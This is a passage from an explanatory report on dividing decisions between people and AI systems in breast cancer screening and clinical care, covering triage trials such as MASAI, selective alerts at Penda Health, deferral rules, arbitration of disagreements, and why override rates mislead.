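*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, which reports the Gaube experiment, calls for better ways to communicate how uncertain the advice is. Showing the system's confidence could direct attention to difficult cases, if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. This would help much less if the system were broken. The Allegheny software treated the false zeros as facts, so a confidence display based on the same inputs would probably not have warned anyone.

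The same account suggests teaching physicians about a system's limitations before they use it. Vinas and colleagues likewise think their participants would have taken the contrary evidence more seriously if they had known the AI was experimental. But people who see many of a system's mistakes in training may then reject its right answers, a problem known as algorithm aversion. Trainers should therefore include examples in which the AI was right and the person was likely to be wrong, and afterwards measure how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

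Neely proposes testing reviewers by planting known errors among their normal cases and measuring how many they catch. This measures over-reliance directly, and an organisation could measure under-reliance in the same way by planting right answers that people tend to reject. Either test would need a fair number of planted cases to give a precise result. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Someone has to remove each planted error before it affects anybody, and the test covers only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of.

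## Dividing the cases between the person and the system

If a system makes 6,000 recommendations a day and a person spends one minute checking each, the checking takes 100 hours a day, which would require 13 people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else. A single reviewer could spend a minute on each of 480 recommendations, or 8% of them, or just under five seconds on each of the 6,000.

An organisation that can't hire 13 reviewers has to decide which cases a person examines and how closely. These are the main arrangements:

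| Arrangement | What people do | What it saves | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | Decide every case with the output in view | Little or nothing, unless the advice speeds up the work | Wrong advice that the person accepts, and the person's own errors that the advice does not correct |
| Independent second reader | One person reads every case, and a panel reviews disagreements | Most of the second person's reading | Cases that the person and the system both get wrong, and wrong decisions by the panel |
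| Triage by risk score | One person reads low-scoring cases, and two read high-scoring ones | The second reading of low-scoring cases | Low-scoring cases that the single reader gets wrong |
| Selective alerts | Work unaided unless the system suspects an error | Time spent reading unremarkable outputs | Errors that the system does not detect, and correct alerts that the person dismisses |
| Deferral | Decide only the cases that the system passes on | All human work on the other cases | The system's errors in the cases it keeps, and people's errors in the rest |

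Deferral is the only one of these arrangements in which some decisions take effect without human involvement, namely those in the cases that the system keeps.

### Advice on every case, and an independent second reader

In most of the experiments described so far, people received advice on every case. This may improve decisions, but the person still has to decide every case and also has to read the advice.

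Using the software as an independent second reader saves radiologists more work. One radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software scores the same images. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. Otherwise, a panel of radiologists may review the case. The software can't sway the radiologist's first reading, but a cancer that both miss never reaches the panel.

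Radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study did not see the software's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. The ratio of cancers found was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), so replacing the second radiologist did not reduce detection.

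The panel uses up part of the time saved. In a programme with 100,000 women, replacing one of two readers with software removes 100,000 readings. If the software's flags send an extra 8,000 women to a panel of two radiologists, the panel adds 16,000 readings, and the saving falls to 84,000. A lower threshold for flagging would send more women to the panel and reduce the saving further.

### Triage by risk score in the MASAI trial

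The MASAI trial used the software's score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
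3. The radiologists knew the score from the start. They first read the images without further help, and for scores of 8 to 10 they then switched on marks that showed suspicious areas.
4. For roughly the top 1% of scores, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist who was unsure could refer any case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

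The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score, even though this might seem to invite automation bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer tumours when they knew that it was likely.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI. The researchers excluded 19 of them from the analysis. The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) and from Gommers and colleagues. The number of interval cancers comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

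| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

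The primary result was non-inferiority, meaning the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers had decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. The trial ruled out a rise that large, so radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers.

Nobody measured how much time this saved. If a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 fewer readings amount to about 970 hours. The true figure would be lower if radiologists take longer over a case that no colleague will read after them. But they referred about the same share of cases to the joint meetings, 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without.

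*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar pattern in Denmark's screening programme. With AI-assisted reading, the workload fell by 33.5%, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures do not come from a randomised trial, so other changes could explain part of the difference.

### What MASAI cannot show about removing the reader

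A radiologist read every examination in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores. The interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, makes it tempting to go further:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Examinations read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

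If the software had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two thirds of their remaining readings, and screening would apparently have missed six of 244 cancers.

But the six cancers in this group are only those that radiologists found, each reading alone and knowing that the software had rated the risk as low. The table leaves out any they missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers, so some cancers do get lower scores.

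The radiologist also used information that the software lacked. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of the 440 recalls were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A service that removed the reader would need another way to act on those reports. The software gave no score for 306 women, so somebody would still have to read their images.

Automatic recall at the top of the scale would cause a different problem by recalling many more women. The software placed 490 women in its highest-risk group. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 women to the 861 whom radiologists recalled in the whole AI group, an increase of 35%. A few of the 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, but most of them probably did not.

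Every group in the trial had a radiologist, so these calculations can't replace a trial of that arrangement. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, says the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, The ASCO Post).

MASAI also tested triage and the marks on the images together, so it can't show which increased detection. It used one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine, one version of the software and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. A service with less experienced readers might get worse results from single reading. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the software too much once studies have shown it to be safe. Triage makes this more dangerous, because for more than 90% of women no second radiologist would routinely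 check the images for missed cancers.

### Alerts that interrupt selectively

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model as a safety net. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks the medical record whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. If it finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious one produces a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can keep their decision.

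The clinician therefore makes a judgment before seeing any advice, as in cognitive forcing, and reads the advice only when there seems to be a reason to. Reading every response would be hard at Penda's scale. The software made more than 8,000 checks a day, and at one minute per response, reading them all would have taken over 130 hours each day.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much depended on what triggered an alert and when the check ran. Red alerts about incomplete patient histories appeared so often in testing that Penda made the threshold more lenient, but it kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature. It had also tried running the check when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to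 change it.

Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and employees of both organisations wrote the paper. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

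In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These are rough measures, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

At first, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the rate was similar for clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians, made the software faster and told each clinician how they ranked among their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The ranking is a risky incentive because it rewards clinicians for resolving an alert even when the alert is wrong.

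Selective alerts also miss many errors. This table shows how often physicians found an error, by the colour of the tool's last response in that category:

| Last response | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment, though a fifth of the diagnoses that ended on green still contained an error. For tests, the colour made no measurable difference, so a green tick did not confirm that the tests were right.

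The physicians judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten patients answered.

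A later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and measured patient outcomes more directly. Some of its authors were Penda employees, but most came from other institutions. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit to patients, although the notes did improve. With so few failures in either group, it could easily have missed a small benefit.

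Experts in this trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Much of this looks like under-reliance, even though clinicians were expected to take red alerts seriously.

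### When to pass a case to a person

Under deferral, the system decides the cases it is suited to and passes the rest to a person. It should pass on case *x* when

person's expected loss on x + cost of review < system's expected loss on x

The expected loss is the loss from each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. In the earlier example, a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, and the threshold for recall is about 2%. We can count a needless recall as a loss of 1 unit, a missed cancer as 50, and a radiologist's time for one review as 0.05. The system would recall a woman whose images give her a 3% chance of cancer. This would be a mistake if she were healthy, so the expected loss is 0.97 × 1 = 0.97.

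Suppose that on images like hers, a radiologist detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. The radiologist's expected loss is

0.03 × 0.20 × 50 + 0.97 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.30 + 0.097 ≈ 0.40

With the cost of review, the total is 0.45. This is less than 0.97, so the system should pass the case on.

Now suppose another woman also has a 3% chance of cancer, but her dense breast tissue makes the images hard for people to read. A radiologist detects only 50% of cancers on such images and clears 70% of healthy women. The radiologist's expected loss rises to 1.04, or 1.09 with the cost of review, so the system should keep the case.

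For a woman with a 0.1% chance of cancer, the system would give a clear result, with an expected loss of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. This equals the cost of review, so consulting even a radiologist who never made a mistake would not reduce the total expected loss.

Time spent reviewing one case is time the reviewer can't spend on another. If a service has time for 480 reviews a day, it should rank all 6,000 cases by how much a reviewer would reduce the expected loss, and send the top 480 for review. This has the same effect as raising the minimum reduction required for review until only those 480 cases qualify.

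### Why the system's confidence is not enough

A simpler rule would send people the cases in which the system has the lowest confidence, meaning the lowest estimated probability that its own answer is right. This takes no account of how well people do on those cases. Suppose a reviewer has time for one of these two invented groups:

| | System's confidence | System right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
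| 100 faint images | Low | 60 | 62 |
| 100 images from an unfamiliar scanner | High | 80 | 95 |

If the reviewer takes the faint images, where the system's confidence is lowest, 62 + 80 = 142 decisions are correct. If the reviewer takes the images from the unfamiliar scanner instead, 60 + 95 = 155 are correct. The reviewer is much better than the system at reading the images from that scanner, but a rule based on confidence would not send them to the reviewer.

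The scanner images also show that a system can be wrong while reporting high confidence. This is more dangerous with deferral than with advice on every case, because nobody reviews the cases that the system keeps. If it keeps 5,500 cases a day at a reported confidence of 99%, the organisation will expect 55 errors a day. If the true accuracy is 97%, there will be 165.

Learning-to-defer methods try to solve the first problem by modelling the person's errors as well as the system's. The developers need past cases for which they know the inputs, the person's decision and the correct answer. They use these to fit a model that predicts the answer and learns when to pass a case to the person. They judge the model by the combined loss of the person and the system, so it can do well even if it is poor at cases that people handle easily. *Consistent estimators for learning to defer to an expert*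 (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes one such method.

The data needed to divide the cases are often hard to get. A court can't observe what a detained person would have done if released, and a newly hired radiologist has no record from which to estimate their errors. People may also change how they work once they receive only selected cases. The MASAI researchers expected radiologists to read differently when they knew how likely cancer was, and a model fitted to ordinary reading would not account for that. The system may also lack a relevant fact, such as a lump that the woman mentioned, and so keep a case that it should have passed to a person.

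### Narrowing the person's options

Another approach leaves every decision with a person but restricts what they can choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a system in which an AI model scores every possible action from 0 to 1. The person may choose only among actions whose score is close enough to the best one. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close. Suppose four actions score 1.00, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.40. If ε is 0.10, the person can choose among the first three. If ε is 1, they can choose any action, and if it is 0, they essentially have to take the AI's favourite. (The actual system also gives the lower-ranked actions a small random boost.)

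The designers look for the value of ε that gives the best results in practice, so the person does not have to judge when to trust the AI, a judgment people often make badly. Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in ε can change average performance only by a limited amount. Their search method therefore tests a few values, drops the ranges that do clearly worse and searches the rest more closely.

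They tested the system with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, while fire could spread from the others. The system greyed out the burning tiles the player was not allowed to choose. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The performance measure roughly tracks the number of tiles lost, so players lost about 30% and 2% fewer tiles, respectively. This is a small amount of complementarity. By these figures, the AI alone would have lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided people, so most of the improvement came from the AI. The researchers also picked the best of many settings after seeing the results,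 which can exaggerate a small gain. But the difference from the AI alone was statistically significant, and several settings showed an advantage.

Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and say that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety and fairness. They also say that their method ensures average performance at least as good as the person or the AI alone, because the search can always settle on giving the person full choice or almost none. This guarantee depends on choosing ε well and may not hold if conditions change afterwards.

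Restricting the person's choices also prevents them from overriding the system in ways the designers did not foresee. If a doctor knows that a patient is allergic to every drug on the permitted list, but the AI was not given that information, the doctor needs to be able to choose something else. A hospital could let doctors choose treatments outside the list, but it would then have to test the system again, because doctors might also do so when the right treatment was on the list.

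## Investigating cases where the person and the system disagree

When people can override a system, they will sometimes disagree with it. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two answers must be wrong, so reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to find errors. But counting disagreements doesn't show who was wrong or why, and the people running the service need to know both before they can fix anything.

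### Six steps

A screening service could investigate its disagreement cases as follows:

1. The radiologist records a judgment before seeing the software's output.
2. The software logs every case in which the two differ, and the radiologist writes down a reason for keeping or changing their answer.
3. A reviewer settles the case, ideally without knowing which opinion came from the software.
4. The service waits for the reference outcome.
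5. Somebody classifies the cause of the disagreement.
6. The service looks for patterns across many cases and acts on them.

Unless radiologists record their own judgement before they see the software's, reviewers can't tell from the records whether a radiologist saw the tumour or went along with the software's flag. Radiologists have to write down their reasons before the outcome is known, because someone who knows that a woman had cancer will find it hard to remember how the image looked to them at the time. The log also needs the software's version and threshold. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which the manufacturer updated its AI models three times in about 20 months, so an old disagreement may concern a model that is no longer in use.

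The arbitration panel decides what happens to the woman now, but the reference outcome, sometimes known only years later, shows whether the person or the software was right. If a service judges its software by the panel's decisions, it will record a false alarm every time the panel dismisses a correct flag.

### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example in breast screening | How to recognise it | Possible remedy |
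|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The radiologist compares the image with one from three years ago, which the software never received | The answer changes when the reviewer adds or removes the fact | Add the fact to the software's inputs, or send such cases to a person |
| Model error | The software marks a harmless calcium deposit | The software had the relevant information and still got it wrong | A different threshold, retraining, or a warning to users |
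| Human error | The radiologist overlooks a visible tumour | Other radiologists find it without knowing the outcome | Feedback, more time or a second reader |
| Ambiguous standard | Specialists differ on whether a shadow is suspicious | Independent reviewers with the same evidence reach different answers | Clearer criteria |
| Difference over values | Both estimate a 2% chance of cancer, but only one would recall the woman | They agree on the probability and differ on what to do | A threshold set as policy |

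A disagreement can have several causes, and the outcome alone isn't enough to identify them. If a woman whom the radiologist cleared turns out to have cancer, the radiologist's answer was wrong, but it was a mistake only if the images showed signs of the cancer. If they didn't, nobody could have done better with the evidence at the time.

Model errors and human errors may differ. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which software and radiologists had disagreed. The 15 that the software had missed had a median size of 9 mm, while the 11 that at least one radiologist had missed had a median size of 21 mm. Tumours that large are rarely too small to see, so human error is a plausible cause of the radiologists' misses, although size doesn't guarantee visibility.

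Fourteen radiologists described the same 26 cancers. Their agreement was below 0.40 on scales where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With images this difficult, the verdict depends partly on the reviewer. The sample was small and contained only cancers, so it provides no evidence about disagreements over healthy women.

### What happened to 93 correct flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied arbitration with stored mammograms from 50,000 women at two London services. They excluded about 9% of the women, nearly all because the software could not process their images. For the other 45,602, they compared the readings two people had already made with a workflow in which the Google system from the Kelly study replaced the second reader.

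Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two workflows. They saw any earlier mammograms, the human readers' notes and, where the software was the second reader, the areas it had marked. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care, because the women had been screened years earlier.

In this table, "before" counts a woman as flagged if either of the two readers flagged her:

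| | One reader and software, before | After arbitration | Two readers, before | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 352 cancers found at the original screen | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Sensitivity, 136 interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity, 235 cancers found at the next screen | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

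Arbitration removed most of the software's apparent advantage in finding cancers earlier. Before arbitration, one reader and the software together flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, and two human readers flagged 21. After arbitration, 12 and 8 remained flagged. The workflow with software was no worse than two human readers, within a preset margin, but it did not lead to earlier detection. In the Kelly study's simulation, the same system had raised detection by 17.7%. With people arbitrating, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that chance could explain.

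In arbitration, the pairs correctly overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 flags on women without cancer. They also overruled 93 correct flags, of which 13 were on cancers that the original screening had found, 28 on interval cancers and 52 on cancers found at the next screen.

Whether those 93 decisions were mistakes depends on what the pairs could see. For 84 of the women, experts had recorded where the cancer was, so Warren and colleagues could compare that place with the software's marks:

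| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 cases, the software correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place. If a pair of readers inspected the marked area, found it harmless and cleared her, they had judged the mark correctly. The 24 cases with correctly placed marks are more likely to involve human error, but even they don't prove that a tumour was visible, because for cancers that appeared later, the experts marked where the tumour would have been.

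Missing information may explain some of the dismissals. The pairs had earlier mammograms for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in that workflow, and the software did not use earlier images. A pair that saw no change in three years had a reason to doubt the flag. Earlier images can't explain all the dismissals, though, because the pairs said these images had changed their decision only slightly more often than usual (66% against 60%). The software also displayed no score, so nobody could tell a flag that barely crossed the threshold from one far above it.

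The published rates suggest that the pairs had little evidence to distinguish interval and next-screen cancers from false alarms. They overruled 74% of the flags on women without cancer and about 76% of the correct flags on interval and next-screen cancers (80 of roughly 105). But they overruled only 13 of about 332 correct flags on cancers that the original screening had found.

Whether it would have been worth recalling every woman whose flag the pairs overruled also depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. Recalling them all would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer. The ratio would have been about 48 to 1 if doctors had found cancer only in the 48 women for whom the software had marked at least one cancer correctly. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, as in the earlier example, the recalls would have been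 worthwhile at either ratio, though only barely at the second. They would not have been worthwhile at either ratio if a missed cancer is only 20 times as bad.

Counting all 93 decisions as human errors would therefore be wrong. Some probably were errors, especially in the 13 cases where other readers had found the cancer on the same images. In many of the rest, the pairs seem to have judged the visible evidence reasonably and been unlucky.

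The extra disagreements also created work, and how much depended on each service's rules:

| | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to arbitration | Disagreements only | Every proposed recall |
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with software as second reader | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |

The second service's increase looks small partly because it was already arbitrating many cases. Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, and estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first service and 44% at the second. Under the same assumption, the published counts seem to give a smaller saving of about a third at each service.

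### Whether the reviewer should know the source

Warren and colleagues could not hide the source of each opinion from the pairs, because the software's marks appeared on the images and the human readers' marks were on paper. The pairs may have dismissed some flags simply because they came from software.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either software or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. All marks appeared as identical boxes. In a random half of the cases, the second reader was told whether the first reader was software or a radiologist.

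Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reading came from software or a radiologist, and in 13.6% when they did not. They were more willing to correct software than people. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a reading by software as after one by a radiologist, adjusting for whether the first reading was correct. Most of these corrections removed false alarms.

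The same readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the software and none from human first readers, which weakens the apparent case for telling reviewers the source. They knew the source in seven of the 13 cases and didn't know it in six, so distrust of software can't be the only explanation. The software's marks may have been less convincing, for example because the box was too large or the tumour too faint. Its false alarms may likewise have been easier to recognise than a colleague's. The final decisions were still less accurate with software first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

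The actual rates would probably differ in routine screening, where cancer is rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two readings of the same 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% during ordinary screening, but radiologists in the study flagged 59% when working without AI. Sossavi and colleagues' random comparisons should apply to routine screening better than their percentages do.

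Real decisions in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial point towards distrust of software, though not conclusively. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives these results from the panel discussions:

| Who had flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |

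For every 1,000 women flagged only by the software, the panel would recall 46 and find about ten cancers. For every 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist, it would recall 142 and find about five. This could mean that the panel should have recalled more of the software's cases, or that it picked out the few with obvious signs and left hardly any cancers among the rest. The trial's researchers acknowledge that the images flagged only by the software may have shown less obvious signs. Follow-up for interval cancers should help to settle the question.

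A service could get the benefits of both approaches by asking the reviewer to judge each case twice, first with all marks in the same format and again after learning whether the person or the software made each mark. The first answer is better for finding out who was right. The second lets the reviewer use what they know about the software's typical mistakes, and comparing the two answers shows how much knowing the source sways them. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it would take longer.

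### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

In the German study, PRAIM, the first two steps were part of everyday screening. Radiologists using the AI-supported viewer read each mammogram themselves. If they found nothing suspicious but the software rated the case as highly suspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of these and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though a second radiologist also read every mammogram and might have caught some.

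The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knew how many of the women in these cases had cancer, because women who are not recalled do not have the tests that would show it. The PRAIM researchers expected to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM also recorded disagreements in the other direction. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, but radiologists took 8,032 of these to a panel, which recalled 1,905 women. Nearly all of the recalls were false alarms, but 20 of the women had cancer and would have received a clear result if the software's tag had been final. These disagreements are harder to interpret than the alerts because radiologists could see the normal tag before they opened the images. Some of them probably looked less closely as a result, which would make their agreement with the tag poor evidence that it was right.

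### Errors on which both agree

Even a complete investigation of disagreements leaves out the cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake. For yes-or-no decisions, the quantities are related like this:

person's error rate + system's error rate = disagreement rate + 2 × share of cases where both are wrong

A case that only one of them gets wrong adds one error on the left and one disagreement on the right. A case that both get wrong adds two errors and no disagreement. In the earlier thousand cases, where the radiologist was wrong in 200 and the AI in 150, this gives

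20% + 15% = 25% + 2 × 5%

Suppose the service correctly settles all 250 disagreements from 1,000 cases and finds that the radiologist was wrong in 150 and the AI in 100. The AI is therefore more accurate by five percentage points. But the service can't tell how accurate either of them is, because the log of disagreements leaves out cases where both were wrong. If there were no such cases, their error rates would be 15% and 10%. If there were 200, the rates would be 35% and 30%.

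Shared errors can outnumber the errors that disagreements reveal. In the Sossavi study, the second reader's final decision missed a cancer 45 times. The first reader had also missed it in 32 of these cases, so a log of disagreements would have contained only the other 13. Second readers in that study could see the first reader's marks, which probably made shared errors more common. But independent readers also tend to fail on the same images. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes the researcher Sarah Verboom as saying that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where her team's AI was less certain.

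The service therefore has to check some of the agreed cases as well. The two agree on 750 of the thousand cases, including the 50 shared errors. A random sample of 200 of these should contain about 13 shared errors, from which the service would estimate roughly 49 in total. But the sample could easily contain anywhere from 7 to 19 by chance, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 26 to 71.

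Screening needs much larger samples, because most of the cases where the reader and the software agree are healthy women. In the Warren study, roughly 39,800 women were flagged by neither the first reader nor the software, and about 250 of them had cancer. A random sample of 200 of these women would include about one with cancer. The service could instead sample one in ten of the women whose scores were just below the threshold and one in 200 of the others. To estimate the total, it would count each error in the first group as ten and each error in the second as 200. This samples more heavily where shared errors are more likely, but a single error found in the second group would raise the estimate by 200.

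Checking the sampled images requires better evidence than the original readers had, such as further imaging or years of follow-up. Another radiologist's opinion is not enough, since that radiologist may miss the same faint tumours.

### When the outcome arrives late

Screening programmes can find many errors shared by radiologists and AI by checking a cancer registry for women who developed cancer after a clear result. The registry includes these women whether or not the radiologist and the AI agreed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, which analysed 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme.

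| Time from screening to diagnosis | Women |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 14 |
| 7 to 12 months | 30 |
| 13 to 18 months | 36 |
| 19 to 24 months | 39 |

If the programme had closed its files after a year, it would have counted 75 of these 119 women as correctly cleared.

Three radiologists re-read the original mammograms without knowing where the cancers were. The researchers mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists would not assume there was always something to find. The radiologists saw enough to recommend further tests in 37 of the 119 cases. They saw no reason to in the other 82, so the original readers had probably not made an avoidable mistake in those cases.

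The software scored 30 of the 119 mammograms at 50 or more out of 100. The radiologists recommended further tests for 19 of those 30, but for only 18 of the other 89. This suggests that software often flags signs that people can also see when they look again, which may apply to the flags that the London pairs overruled. However, the software and patients in London were different. A score of 50 or more is also not rare, since 13.4% of women without cancer receive one, according to Subelack and colleagues.

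Recall would not have saved all of these women from a late diagnosis. During the original screening, a panel had discussed 31 of the 119, and 16 had had further tests that found no cancer. The software could most clearly have helped in the roughly 13 of the 30 high-scoring cases that had never reached a panel.

Outside medicine, the reference outcome may never be observed, as when a defendant stays in jail. Investigators can still check the inputs. In Allegheny County, recalculating the scores identified the wrong ones without information about which children were in danger. When an agency can't observe outcomes, missing information and faulty data are often the only causes of disagreement it can confirm, and it should be slow to call a disagreement anyone's error.

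### Why override rates mislead

The override rate is one minus the acceptance rate, so it is an equally poor measure of quality. It can be high even when the software is good, or low because people trust the software when they shouldn't.

At four Hungarian screening sites, software checked the mammograms of women whom two readers had already cleared, and an extra radiologist reviewed each one that it flagged. In routine use, the extra radiologist overrode 96% of the 1,186 flags but recalled the other 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer that the first two readers had missed (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*). Some of the researchers worked for the software's manufacturer.

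Ng and colleagues also calculated the effect of a stricter threshold. The radiologist would have reviewed 457 flags, recalled 24 women and found ten of the 11 cancers. The work would have fallen by more than half, but the override rate would have barely changed, at 95%.

Rates from different workflows can't be compared either, because they count different things:

| Study | Flags counted | Overruled |
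|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Alerts on mammograms that a radiologist had just cleared | 52% |
| Warren and colleagues | All of the software's flags | About 67% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Flags from the software alone | 95% |
| Ng and colleagues, routine use | Flags on women whom two readers had cleared | 96% |

The same decisions by Warren and colleagues' pairs would give an override rate of 5% instead of 67% if overrides were reported as a share of all the women screened.

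A falling disagreement rate can be a bad sign. Suppose disagreements drop from 25% to 10% of the thousand cases, while the radiologist's and the AI's error rates stay at 20% and 15%. The share of cases in which both are wrong must then have risen from 5% to 12.5%, by the equation above. That could happen if the radiologist had started to copy the AI, including its mistakes.

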